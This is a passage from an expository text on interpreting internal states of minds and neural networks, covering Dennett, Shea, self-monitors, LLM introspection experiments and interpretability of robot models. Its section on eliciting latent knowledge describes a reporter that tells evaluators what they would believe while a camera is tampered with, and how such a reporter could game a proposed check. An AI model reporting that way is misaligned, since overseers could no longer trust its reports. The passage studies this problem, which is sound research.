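3. Instruments can detect those differences.
4. The translated beliefs fit the person's life and the beliefs they evidently have.
5. Some mechanism reads the sentences and uses them to control behaviour.
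6. The translated beliefs are mostly consistent with one another.

The fifth condition excludes codes that only an observer uses. Dennett cites a case in which researchers found accurate information about wing position in a locust's nervous system. When they replaced this signal with a random one, the locust flew just as well.

Conditions 4 and 6 make it hard to translate one belief at a time. Suppose a scientist rewires Tom, an only child, to believe that he has an older brother in Cleveland. A friend asks for the brother's name. Tom may realise that he has no brother, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother. Someone who simply believed he had a brother would not respond in either way. To insert the belief successfully, the scientist would have to insert many others that fit with it.

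Dennett also argues that sentences can't be the brain's only way of storing information. People know endless trivial facts, such as that salt isn't green and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. No brain has room for them all, so it would have to deduce most of them from a smaller store. The mechanism that does this needs information about which sentences to retrieve and what follows from them. If that information were also stored as sentences, another mechanism would have to retrieve those, and so on without end. Some of the information must therefore lie in how a mechanism works, so a complete list of someone's stored sentences would leave out part of what they know.

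The remaining information may not follow a code that anyone could learn. Nine light bulbs in a row have 2⁹ = 512 patterns of on and off, enough to represent the numbers from 0 to 511. If each bulb stands for a fixed amount and the amounts add up, as in binary notation, an observer who knows this can work out the whole code from nine examples, one for each bulb. If someone assigned the numbers to patterns at random, the bulbs would carry just as much information, but after an observer had learned 500 of the patterns, there would still be 12! (about 479 million) ways to match the other twelve to their numbers.

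With a random code, an observer has to work out each pattern's content from its role in the whole system. Dennett concludes that if two translations fit the behaviour equally well, the content is indeterminate. Sam may be such a case, because even if his last thought was that he had fathered a great artist, he may have been deceiving himself. Someone who thinks there must be a hidden fact about Sam's belief can reply that Dennett has shown only how hard that fact would be to discover. Dennett answers that this conviction rested on the idea of brain writing, and that nothing else so far supports it.

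### Content through use

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a more systematic way to choose between readings. He starts from a system's *task functions*, the outcomes that it achieves reliably in varied conditions and that evolution, learning or a similar process has preserved. He then looks for relations that the system could exploit between its internal states and the world. Some are correlations, and others are structural correspondences, as when place cells that tend to fire together stand for neighbouring places. The relation that directly explains how the system achieves the outcome determines the content of the internal states.

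For example, a state in a robot's arm controller may correlate with both the cup's distance and the size of the cup's image in the camera. Training preserved the controller's way of reaching because it brought the hand to the cup. The distance explains this success directly, whereas the image size helps explain it only because nearer cups look larger. On this account, the state therefore represents distance. If an unusually small cup makes the robot reach too far, the state misrepresents the distance, even though it matches the image size exactly.

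Philosophers often discuss a harder case, the frog's response to flies. One state in the frog's brain is active for flies, for food, and for small dark moving things, which in its normal surroundings are nearly always the same objects. When a pellet is flicked past the frog, the state is accurate if it means "small dark moving thing" but inaccurate if it means "food" or "fly". Shea's method seems to favour "food" over "small dark moving thing", because eating kept frogs alive. It has more trouble separating "food" from "fly" if the frog eats little else.

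The philosopher Frances Egan objects that Shea's account has an unacknowledged pragmatic element. If she is right, the content assigned to a state depends partly on what researchers want to explain. An engineer who asks why the arm usually succeeds may say the state represents distance, while one who asks why it fails with small cups may find "image size" more useful. The two engineers could agree about every cause and effect in the robot and still describe the state differently.

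### Reporting what a model knows or what a judge would believe

Engineers face a practical version of this difficulty when they train one network to report on another. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes a possible series of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good. But some actions make the video look good by tampering with the camera while a thief takes the diamond.

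To find out, engineers add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They want the reporter to be a *direct translator*. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, while people think in terms like "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". A direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the right description. The answer omits the exact position, but it is true and fully answers the question.

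Training could instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | The diamond | No | Yes |

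People can give reliable answers only for cases like those in the first two rows, where both reporters are right and so have the same training loss. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies their mistakes. Matched pairs fixed the red-blue swap, but they don't help here unless some come from cases that fool people, and nobody can label those correctly.

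*Prizes for ELK proposals* raises the same concern about searching for any map between the predictor's model of the world and a person's. The search may find a map that translates the observations correctly and fills in everything else by human reasoning. One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could pass this test without translating anything. If a person who saw the video would be 90% sure that the diamond was there, the reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and answer "no" one time in ten. Its answers would depend on the state, but not on the part that concerns the diamond.

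Researchers now apply the same contrast to language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that these models often contain more relevant knowledge than they express. For example, they can estimate whether their own answers are probably correct. The method trains a model on answers suited to evaluators of different quality, then asks it for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. This training gives the model a pattern to extend, but the model may extend it wrongly because people can't supply examples from the ideal evaluator.

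Unlike in Sam's case, there is a fact about whether the diamond is in the vault. The two reporters give conflicting answers about it, and the training data don't determine which reporter the engineers have built.

### How causes and success rule out rivals

The best reply to worries about indeterminacy is that most rival readings of a state fail once we consider what it does as well as what it correlates with. *True Believers* makes this case by imagining a thermostat with an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear for complaints about the cold, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses and buys its own fuel. Each addition gives the device's internal states more causes and effects, and a correct reading has to fit them all. The device could once have regulated a water tank, but now it makes sense only as something that heats a room.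 Dennett thinks only one reading of a system as complex as a person is left in practice, though others are always possible in principle.

Size therefore helps an observer, as Minsky's argument also implies. A rich system is harder to describe completely, but it provides more evidence about what each of its states stands for.

The reply works well for the robot. If its states for red and blue were swapped relative to its words, it would fetch the wrong cup. Changing a state that stands for the elbow's direction should move the elbow. In the vault, the predictor can predict what the camera will show after the tampering ends only if some part of its state represents where the diamond really went. This is a good reason to interpret that part as being about the diamond and not the video. An engineer who found that part could change it without changing the predicted video. A direct translator would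 then change its answer about the diamond, but a human simulator would not.

A translation depends on finding the right part of the state, which may be spread over thousands of units. Some rival translations remain possible because they agree in every situation the system has met. For example, a robot that has only handled cups may have a state that stands for cups, or for anything small with a handle. Both readings predict the same grasp for every cup, but they predict different answers if someone puts a small milk jug on the table and asks the robot how many cups there are.

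## Self-monitoring and the gap between report and process

A robot can report on its internal states through a self-monitor, a subsystem that represents the states or performance of other parts of the same system. Asking the robot would be easier than working out what each state stands for, but the monitor receives only some of the information in those parts and converts it into its own format. Its reports can therefore be incomplete or wrong even when every part works as its designer intended.

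### What a monitor receives and sends out

Suppose a monitor checks a robot arm with seven joints. For each joint it receives an error, the difference between the commanded angle and the measured one, 500 times a second. The planner can't use 3,500 numbers a second, so the monitor combines the seven errors at each moment into one score, their root mean square:

score = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₇²) / 7]

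If the score stays above 0.8° for a fifth of a second, the monitor sends the planner the message "arm off course".

A heavy cup might make every joint lag by 1°, which gives a score of 1°. A jammed elbow that is off by 2.65° while the other joints are exact gives the same score. The planner gets the same true message in both cases, although it should slow down for the heavy cup and stop for the jammed elbow.

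If the monitor passed on all the errors, the ambiguity would disappear, but the planner would have to do the monitoring itself. A useful monitor often needs a different format from the process it monitors. To decide whether the arm or the camera is unreliable, the planner has to compare them, which is easier if the monitor rates both on one scale than if it passes on errors in angles and pixels. The monitor may also need to represent facts that the process can't, such as the failure of the last three grasps, which no set of joint angles can express.

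### Sloman's meta-management

A controller that handled every possible circumstance would be very complex. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that it is often simpler to add another mechanism that monitors the controller and adjusts it, replaces it, or changes its future behavior. Sloman calls this *meta-management* because it includes control as well as observation.

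Sloman's design for a human-like mind, H-CogAff, has layers that run at the same time. Reactive processes respond directly to the surroundings, deliberative processes compare possible actions, and meta-management inspects and redirects the others. For example, if a robot's planner keeps rejecting the same three paths around a bowl, meta-management might stop the search and prompt the planner to consider moving the bowl.

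H-CogAff also has alarms, which can interrupt the other processes in an emergency. They rely on fast, crude pattern recognition, so they sometimes go off needlessly or miss a danger. Meta-management can adjust how easily they interrupt, perhaps by raising the threshold while a robot is carrying something that a sudden stop would spill.

Meta-management has to represent other representations. If the planner has the goal On(c, shelf), the monitor must record that the planner has this goal without adopting the goal itself. It must also account for information the planner lacks. Suppose the vision system has identified *c* as Mary's mug but hasn't passed this on to the planner. A monitor that described the planner as "moving Mary's mug" would be right about the object, but someone who relied on that description would wrongly expect the planner to stop when told to leave Mary's mug alone.

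Sloman treats introspection as a kind of perception, so it can be mistaken. He accepts some philosophers' claim that people can't be mistaken about how things seem to them, but only in the sense that a voltmeter can't be mistaken about what voltage it reports, even though the actual voltage may be different. A monitor may also develop its own categories for the states it observes, such as kinds of taste or colour sensation. If these categories are defined only by how that monitor sorts its inputs, they may be impossible to communicate to anyone else.

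Monitors can fail too, and adding another monitor above each one doesn't solve the problem, because the new monitor can also fail. Catriona Kennedy, a doctoral student, built a software protection system in which several monitors checked the main program and one another. After training, each could detect a change in any part of the system and restore the original code, so an intruder had to disable all of them at once. This shows that such a design can work, but Sloman doesn't claim that it occurs in nature.

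### The attention schema

In the brain, attention is a competition between signals, and the winners have more influence on later processing. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed that the brain monitors this competition using a simplified model of it, the *attention schema*. The brain uses a similar model of the body's shape and position to control movement.

The attention schema represents what a person is attending to and what is likely to follow from it. It leaves out the neurons and the competition among signals, because those details wouldn't help control attention. According to Graziano, when people say they are aware of a cup, and describe awareness as something inside them that takes hold of the cup, they are describing the contents of the schema. On this account, their reports are a good guide to what they are attending to but a poor guide to how attention works.

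In 2021, Andrew Wilterson and Graziano tested the claim that a model of attention helps to control attention. They used an artificial agent that learned to catch a ball while seeing clearly only through a small window, which it had to move around the scene. The agent learned the task when it had a simple representation of the window's current state and did much worse without one, which supports the claim. The agent made no reports, so the result isn't evidence about why people say they are aware.

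### What typists report and what their fingers do

Logan and Crump's experiment on one-hand typing showed how little typists can say about their own hands. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010), Logan and Crump tested the accuracy of typists' self-reports. Skilled typists typed one word at a time and saw the letters appear on a screen. A program secretly inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly and corrected some words they had mistyped. Logan and Crump compared what the typists reported with how fast they typed, since people usually slow down just after a mistake.

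| What happened | Keystrokes | Screen | Typist's usual report | Typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Right | Right | Correct | Normal |
| Typist's error, left alone | Wrong | Wrong | Error | Slower |
| Error inserted by the program | Right | Wrong | Error | Normal |
| Typist's error, corrected by the program | Wrong | Right | Correct | Slower |

Typists' reports matched what appeared on the screen, while their typing speed matched the keys they had pressed. They accepted blame for errors on the screen that they hadn't made, and took credit for correct words on the screen that they had mistyped.

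The experiment had three versions. In the first, typists answered questions only at the end of the session. In the second, they judged each word right or wrong right after typing it. In the third, Logan and Crump told them that the program inserted and corrected errors, and let them choose between four answers: correct, my error, inserted error and corrected error. Typists still took credit for the corrected words but were less ready to accept blame for the inserted errors.

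Typists reported inserted errors as mistakes but didn't slow down after them as they do after real errors. A single error detector would have to classify the same error as both a mistake and correct typing, so Logan and Crump inferred that there are two detectors. An outer control loop chooses words and checks the screen, while an inner loop produces keystrokes and checks them by the feel of the fingers. The inner loop's results affect typing speed but mostly don't affect what typists report.

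Typists might slow down after hitting a wrong key because the finger starts its next movement from a worse position, which would weaken the case for an inner error detector. Either way, typing speed carried information about the keystrokes that the typists' reports lacked.

### Yang's theory of conscious access

Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, proposes that what people can report depends on a change of format. In this theory, the brain encodes information in two ways. System C ("continuous") uses graded patterns of activity for perception and movement, with many circuits working in parallel. System D ("discrete") uses separate symbols for language, planning and logic, and mostly performs one operation at a time. A person has conscious access to a state when the brain translates it from System C into a symbol in System D and keeps the two in correspondence.

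The kinds of mistakes people make in arithmetic are evidence for two formats. Someone who estimates 3.2 + 4.9 by feel will be off by a small random amount that grows with the size of the numbers, while someone who works with digits will get 8.1 or make a characteristic mistake, such as getting 7.1 after forgetting to carry.

The translation, which Yang calls *T*, maps a neighbourhood of similar states to one symbol. Suppose two reds and an orange lie at 1, 3 and 5 on some scale of activity. The reds are 2 apart and, on average, 3 from the orange. If *T* replaces both reds with a symbol at 2, the distance between them disappears, but they are still 3 from the orange. Someone whose report is based on the symbol can say "red" but not which red. The brain can also turn a symbol back into a continuous pattern, as when someone imagines an apple, but it has to fill in the missing detail from experience.

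Yang makes five main predictions:

1. Brain activity should vary along fewer dimensions in symbolic areas than in sensory ones, and the drop should be larger for stimuli that people consciously access.
2. Differences within a category should shrink in symbolic areas, while differences between categories remain or grow.
3. When the same stimulus appears repeatedly, this collapse into categories should be strong on trials where people report it and weak or absent where they miss it.
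4. The collapse should come after the sensory activity, with a delay that practice shortens but never removes.
5. Imagining a stimulus should produce a simpler and less accurate version of the original sensory pattern, with its category preserved.

Global workspace theory holds that a state becomes conscious when it is broadcast, but Yang predicts that broadcasting a state would not make it reportable if it were still in a continuous format. Higher-order theories hold that a state becomes conscious when another state represents it. Yang objects that animals have graded confidence signals in circuits for ordinary decisions, with no sign that the format changes. A monitor could therefore affect behaviour without contributing to any report, and the inner loop in typing may be an example.

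The paper proposes a theory and reports no new experiments. Yang describes parts of the proposed brain circuit as speculative and sets aside the question of why experience feels like anything. Testing whether the collapse accompanies conscious access is also difficult, because answering "red" requires a category, so the collapse on reported trials might come from preparing the answer. Researchers would have to look for the collapse when people see a stimulus but don't have to report it. The theory also has to explain why people can match a shade with a dial much more precisely than they can name it.

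### Injecting concepts into language models

Experimenters can put a chosen state into a neural network and ask whether it notices, which they can't do with a human brain. Lindsey (2026) calls this method *concept injection* in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the activity of one layer. The prompt was the same with and without the injection.

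A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a model that had already mentioned the concept could have detected the injection by reading its own output. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Across 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models falsely reported one.

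The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" is unlikely to explain the result. Random vectors worked less well, and the model detected only 9 out of 100 even at four times the strength. In one of the stranger failures, with "ocean" injected, the model denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate and must depend causally on that state. The state must influence the report internally, not through the model's earlier output. The model must also first represent the fact that it is in this state, instead of translating the state directly into words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet the last condition.

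Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the typing study. The researchers inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If the researchers had also injected the "bread" vector into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model often said it had meant the word and invented a reason. The injection had no such effect when it came after the word. The model's claim of intent therefore depended on an earlier internal state.

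### How training and prompts change the reports

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues studied how models with public weights detect injected concepts. They report that features responding to an injection suppress those that produce "no" by default. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The ability to tell injections from controls appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before that training, one model produced "yes" about equally often with and without an injection.

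Later training also seems to hide some of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the network's activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose sharply, with some false alarms. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied nearly all injections, although its middle layers contained clear signs of detecting them. The model reported far more injections when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

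In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". Among the attention heads, which move information between words, a small group of "gate" heads affected whether the model reported a position, and a small group of "router" heads helped select which one. Removing the injection's effect on the gate heads could suppress the report even when the router heads still carried the location.

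| Model and condition | Correct reports | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training (Macar and colleagues) | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B after post-training, weaker injection | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with the refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 32B, ordinary prompt (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 0.3% | Baseline |
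| Qwen 32B, prompt with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 points above baseline |
| Gemma 3 12B, finding the position (Zou and colleagues) | 66% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finding the position | 44% | 37% |

The rows measure different things. Lindsey required the model to name the concept, but some of the other detection rates were measured without this requirement. In Zou and colleagues' test, the model chose among ten positions, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. They also kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Even so, small changes affected the results. When they shuffled the digits labelling the positions, Llama gave false alarms on 87% of trials without an injection.

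### Reporting activity along a chosen direction

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to regulate it. They chose a direction *w* in a model's activity and labelled each sentence by

label = 1 if w · h is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

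where *h* is the model's average activity while it reads the sentence. The model saw many labelled examples and then had to label a new sentence.

The model's accuracy improved with more examples. It was highest when the direction separated moral from immoral actions and lower for directions along which the model's activity varied little. The model was less accurate than an ideal observer with access to its activity. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that language models can report only a small part of their internal activity.

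Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that the task may not require any such access, and that the model may have been classifying the sentences instead. They trained simple classifiers on only the initial encoding of the words, before the network had combined them, and these matched or beat the model at predicting the labels for directions of high variance. They also defined the moral direction using shuffled labels, so that it no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

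Singh and colleagues raised the same objection to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), in which models had to report how strongly they favoured a remembered fact over a false one in the prompt. A classifier given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the models or better. In the 2026 study, injecting a state for the false answer also changed the reports while the text stayed the same. Singh and colleagues reply that the injection could have disturbed an ordinary calculation about those names.

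Controlling internal activity is a separate ability from monitoring it. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can raise or lower a score computed from its own activity. A model might succeed just by noticing which sentences score well, so the paper includes tests with sentences that another model wrote, to separate this from control over how the model processes a sentence. As the title indicates, the evidence for such control is limited.

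### Detecting a thought or detecting something odd

Concept injection avoids the problem with the labelling task, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. But Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activity" and "something is unusual" were always true together. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported these as injections. Even when the models could answer that the prompt was responsible, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart.

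Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anomalies. A program that printed "my activity was altered" whenever a number passed a threshold could also detect injections, without representing its own states as states. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on that change internally and isn't a direct translation of it. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. A general anomaly detector would still be useful, like Sloman's alarms, but a user couldn't rely on it to explain what had gone wrong.

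Evidence on whether models can identify the injected concept is mixed. Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, about a third of the log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits that perfect identification would give.

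### Information that doesn't reach the report

Several results from the second half of 2026 compare a model's reports with the output of a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from internal activity. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight models with up to 15 billion parameters. When asked whether anything in their computation had changed, the models separated real changes from sham trials with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model trained to report the changes was almost perfect on new ones, so the task was possible.

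One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence was lower when there had been a change. Its confidence separated the two kinds of trial with a score of 0.647. As with the typists, a graded measure contained information missing from the explicit answer.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for an injected "pain" state. The state changed a model's behaviour, and researchers could decode it where the answer formed. But the model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, except in one case, where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

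A probe's success can also make a correct report less impressive. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, changed a 32-billion-parameter model's activity for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in training, a probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of the model's initial training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. But the model's accuracy was only 37.7% when the change came at a later layer.

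Even when the network was untrained and its weights were random, a probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. The change evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network without a special mechanism for self-monitoring. A model that learns to use this trace can find the altered sentence, but may be unable to report anything else about its computation. Rubin and colleagues' model found the sentence without preference training, perhaps because it only had to choose a sentence and didn't have to decide whether there had been a change.

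These results leave open what the strongest current models can do. Ferrara's models were small, and the newest model Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4.1, is no longer among the strongest. Size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since Zou and colleagues' smallest model had only 4 billion parameters. The choice of concepts, the layer and the wording of the question all seem to matter.

### When a self-report is evidence

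A report is evidence about a process if changing the process changes the report while the other information available to the reporter stays the same. It is a reconstruction if the reporter uses that other information to infer what probably happened. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports alone often can't distinguish between the two, and that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism.

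Reconstructions can be accurate. In ordinary typing, typists are right about nearly every word because the screen normally shows what they typed. But reconstructions can also be convincing and false. Ji-An and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 correctly using several mechanisms at once, including one for sums near 92. When asked how it got the answer, the model described steps it hadn't used.

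*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than an outside observer, a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model used something that the record didn't contain. In a study by Song and colleagues, however, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

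A system's report about itself can be part evidence and part guess. Suppose a robot drops a cup and reports, "My grasp score fell to 0.31 because the cup was slippery." Engineers could replay the same camera images with a different score, then with different readings from the fingertip sensors. If the reported number changes with the score, but the report includes "slippery" regardless of the sensor readings, the number is evidence about the robot's monitor and the explanation is a guess.

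False alarms matter more when the reported event is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations contain an injection, and a model detects 20% of them but gives false alarms in 1% of the rest. It will make 20 correct reports and 999 false ones, so only about 2% of its reports will be right. Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials, but that is too few trials to rule out a rate of 1%, or even close to 3%.

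A denial may be even weaker evidence. The Qwen model denied nearly all injections until its prompt changed, and most of Ferrara's evidence of a change came from the activity rather than the answers. A tool that reads the activity from outside could detect such states when the model's own report omits them.

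## Reading the internal states of models with mixed formats

Tools that read a network's activity from outside don't rely on the network's own report, but each works only if the activity has a certain format. Researchers developed most of these tools on language models, where they can check a reading against words. In a vision-language-action model, a tool may work on the part that processes the instruction but fail on the part that produces the movement.

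### Five tools and their assumptions

In the table, *h* is the network's activity at one layer and one token position, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers.

| Tool | Input | Output | Assumption about format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | *h*, and labelled examples to learn from | An estimate of a chosen property, such as a cup's colour | The property varies along one direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | *h*, without labels | A short list of active features | *h* is a sum of a few directions, each of which stands for something |
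| Activation patching | Activity from two runs of the network | The change in behaviour when activity from one run replaces activity in the other | The same place in the network does the same job in both runs |
| Steering | *h*, a direction and a strength | Changed behaviour | Adding the direction changes one property and little else |
| Activation-to-text translator | *h* | A description in words | Words can express what *h* encodes |

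A linear probe can miss information that is present in a network. Suppose one unit holds a robot's elbow angle, which is −100° when the elbow bends to the right, 0° when the arm is straight and 100° when it bends to the left. The probe applies a weight and a threshold, so it can separate left from right. It can't detect a straight arm, because no single threshold separates 0° from both −100° and 100°. A more complex probe could, but it might also calculate properties that the network never calculates.

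A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites *h* using a large learned dictionary of directions, called features. In a common version, with weights W and an offset b,

z = TopK(W(h − b))
ĥ = Wᵀz + b

TopK keeps the largest *k* numbers and sets the rest to zero, so with *k* = 64, at most 64 of several thousand features are active at once. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to *h*. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, but a feature for closing a gripper may have no such texts.

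In activation patching, a researcher might run a robot model with the instruction "pick up the red cup", then run it with "pick up the blue cup" while copying one layer's activity from the first run into the second. If the arm now goes to the red cup, that activity was enough to determine the choice. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction, such as the difference between the average activity for red and blue cups, to the model's activity during a single run.

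### Decodable but unused

Suppose an arm controller sets the speed of a reach to 2h₁, where h₁ is the distance to the cup. Another number, h₂, is 1 for red cups and 0 for blue ones. A probe can read the colour from h₂ perfectly, but changing h₂ has no effect on the arm. The colour may be there only because it was in the image. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the activity that encodes it and see whether the network's output changes.

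Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, investigated this in five vision-language-action models with 450 million to 7 billion parameters, and in one smaller robot model that takes no instructions. The study first appeared in March 2026, and the revised version covers more than 420,000 attempts at tasks, nearly all in simulation. Probes could tell what type of prompt a model had received, such as a normal, empty or negated one, with over 99% accuracy. But when the researchers removed the instruction, its effect on success depended heavily on the task:

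| Model | Several possible goals in one scene: normal → empty instruction | Scene suggests the goal: normal → empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6% → 5.8% | 91.0% → 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% → 12.0% | 100.0% → 96.0% |
| X-VLA | 94.0% → 10.0% | 100.0% → 60.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0% → 0.0% | 93.0% → 70.0% |
| SmolVLA | – | 89.2% → 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction when the scene suggested the goal, although a probe could still detect the prompt. A model can also need an instruction without following its meaning. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 trials.

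An empty prompt is easy to tell from a full one, so the probe result doesn't show that the network encodes which object the instruction names. The drops in success are also hard to interpret, since an empty instruction is unlike anything in the training data. SmolVLA failed with irrelevant prompts too, which may mean only that unfamiliar text disrupts it.

### Replaying one task in another scene

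Grant and colleagues next recorded a model's activity during one task and copied it into the same model during another. In π0.5, they replaced the activity at all 50 positions of the action chunk in two layers of the action expert, the network that produces the motor commands. The resulting movements resembled the recorded task more than the current one in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Random activity of the same size gave results near chance.

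The effect was also strong in OpenVLA-OFT (96.4%) and X-VLA (99.8%), but not in SmolVLA (52.1%) or GR00T N1.5 (57.0%). These figures leave out movements that resembled both tasks about equally, which matters most for X-VLA. GR00T's figure fell to 6.7% under a measure based on the gripper's velocity.

With π0.5 on a real arm, the copied activity produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and either closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there.

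Grant and colleagues conclude that these models store movements as programs tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why the models often fail when objects move by a few centimetres. However, the two overwritten layers are the last two of the action expert's 18, where the commands are almost finished. If the random starting numbers are also the same, overwriting these layers reproduces the recorded commands exactly. Those commands would miss a moved object even if the model normally tracked objects perfectly. Without the copied activity, the real arm did go to the object's new position.

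The experiment therefore shows that late activity in the action expert is close to a motor format. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark that provides better evidence that the model relies on fixed positions. In that benchmark, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% after objects were moved.

Changes to the language side of the network reveal more about goals. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, then tried to restore the goal by editing one layer. In π0.5, adding a single direction at the instruction's positions led to the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes. The filler alone led to it in 12 episodes, a random direction in 6 and the real instruction in 139.

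In SmolVLA, a single direction never worked, but a separate edit at each position succeeded in 26 of 50 episodes. Separate edits also worked in GR00T (93 of 100) and X-VLA (50 of 90), but had little effect in OpenVLA-OFT. Models that do the same job can therefore represent a goal in different formats. The edits came from runs in which the model was already following the instruction, and no other instruction competed with them, so these results don't show that an edit could override a person's request.

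### When good reconstruction loses the movement

Interpretability researchers often average a model's activity over a text's tokens, as Ji-An and colleagues did for sentences. The average can preserve a sentence's topic because many of the tokens carry information about it. But each position in a chunk of motor commands stands for a different moment, so averaging would mix those moments together.

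Grant and colleagues tested the effect of averaging by replacing a model's activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and letting the robot continue. One kind of autoencoder processed each position separately, while the other processed the average over all positions and gave every position the same result.

| Model | Success without an autoencoder | Each position separately | Average over positions |
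|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action module) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

In π0.5, averaging almost eliminated success even though the autoencoder explained over 95% of the variance in the activity. This could happen if, for example, 95% of the variance came from differences between scenes, which affect all 50 positions alike, and the other 5% came from differences between moments in the chunk, which average out to zero. A perfect reconstruction of the average would then explain 95% of the variance but would not distinguish reaching from gripping or letting go.

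The result also depends on how researchers put the reconstruction back into the model. When they kept the original activity and added only the autoencoder's change, the damage mostly disappeared in single tests of OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA. They did not try this with π0.5. Keeping the original activity preserves the differences between positions, but doesn't mean that the averaged features capture them. In the same tests, fully replacing the activity left GR00T and X-VLA with only 2.0% and 3.3% success, which is hard to reconcile with their much higher averages in the table. This makes the conclusion that these two models tolerate averaging less secure.

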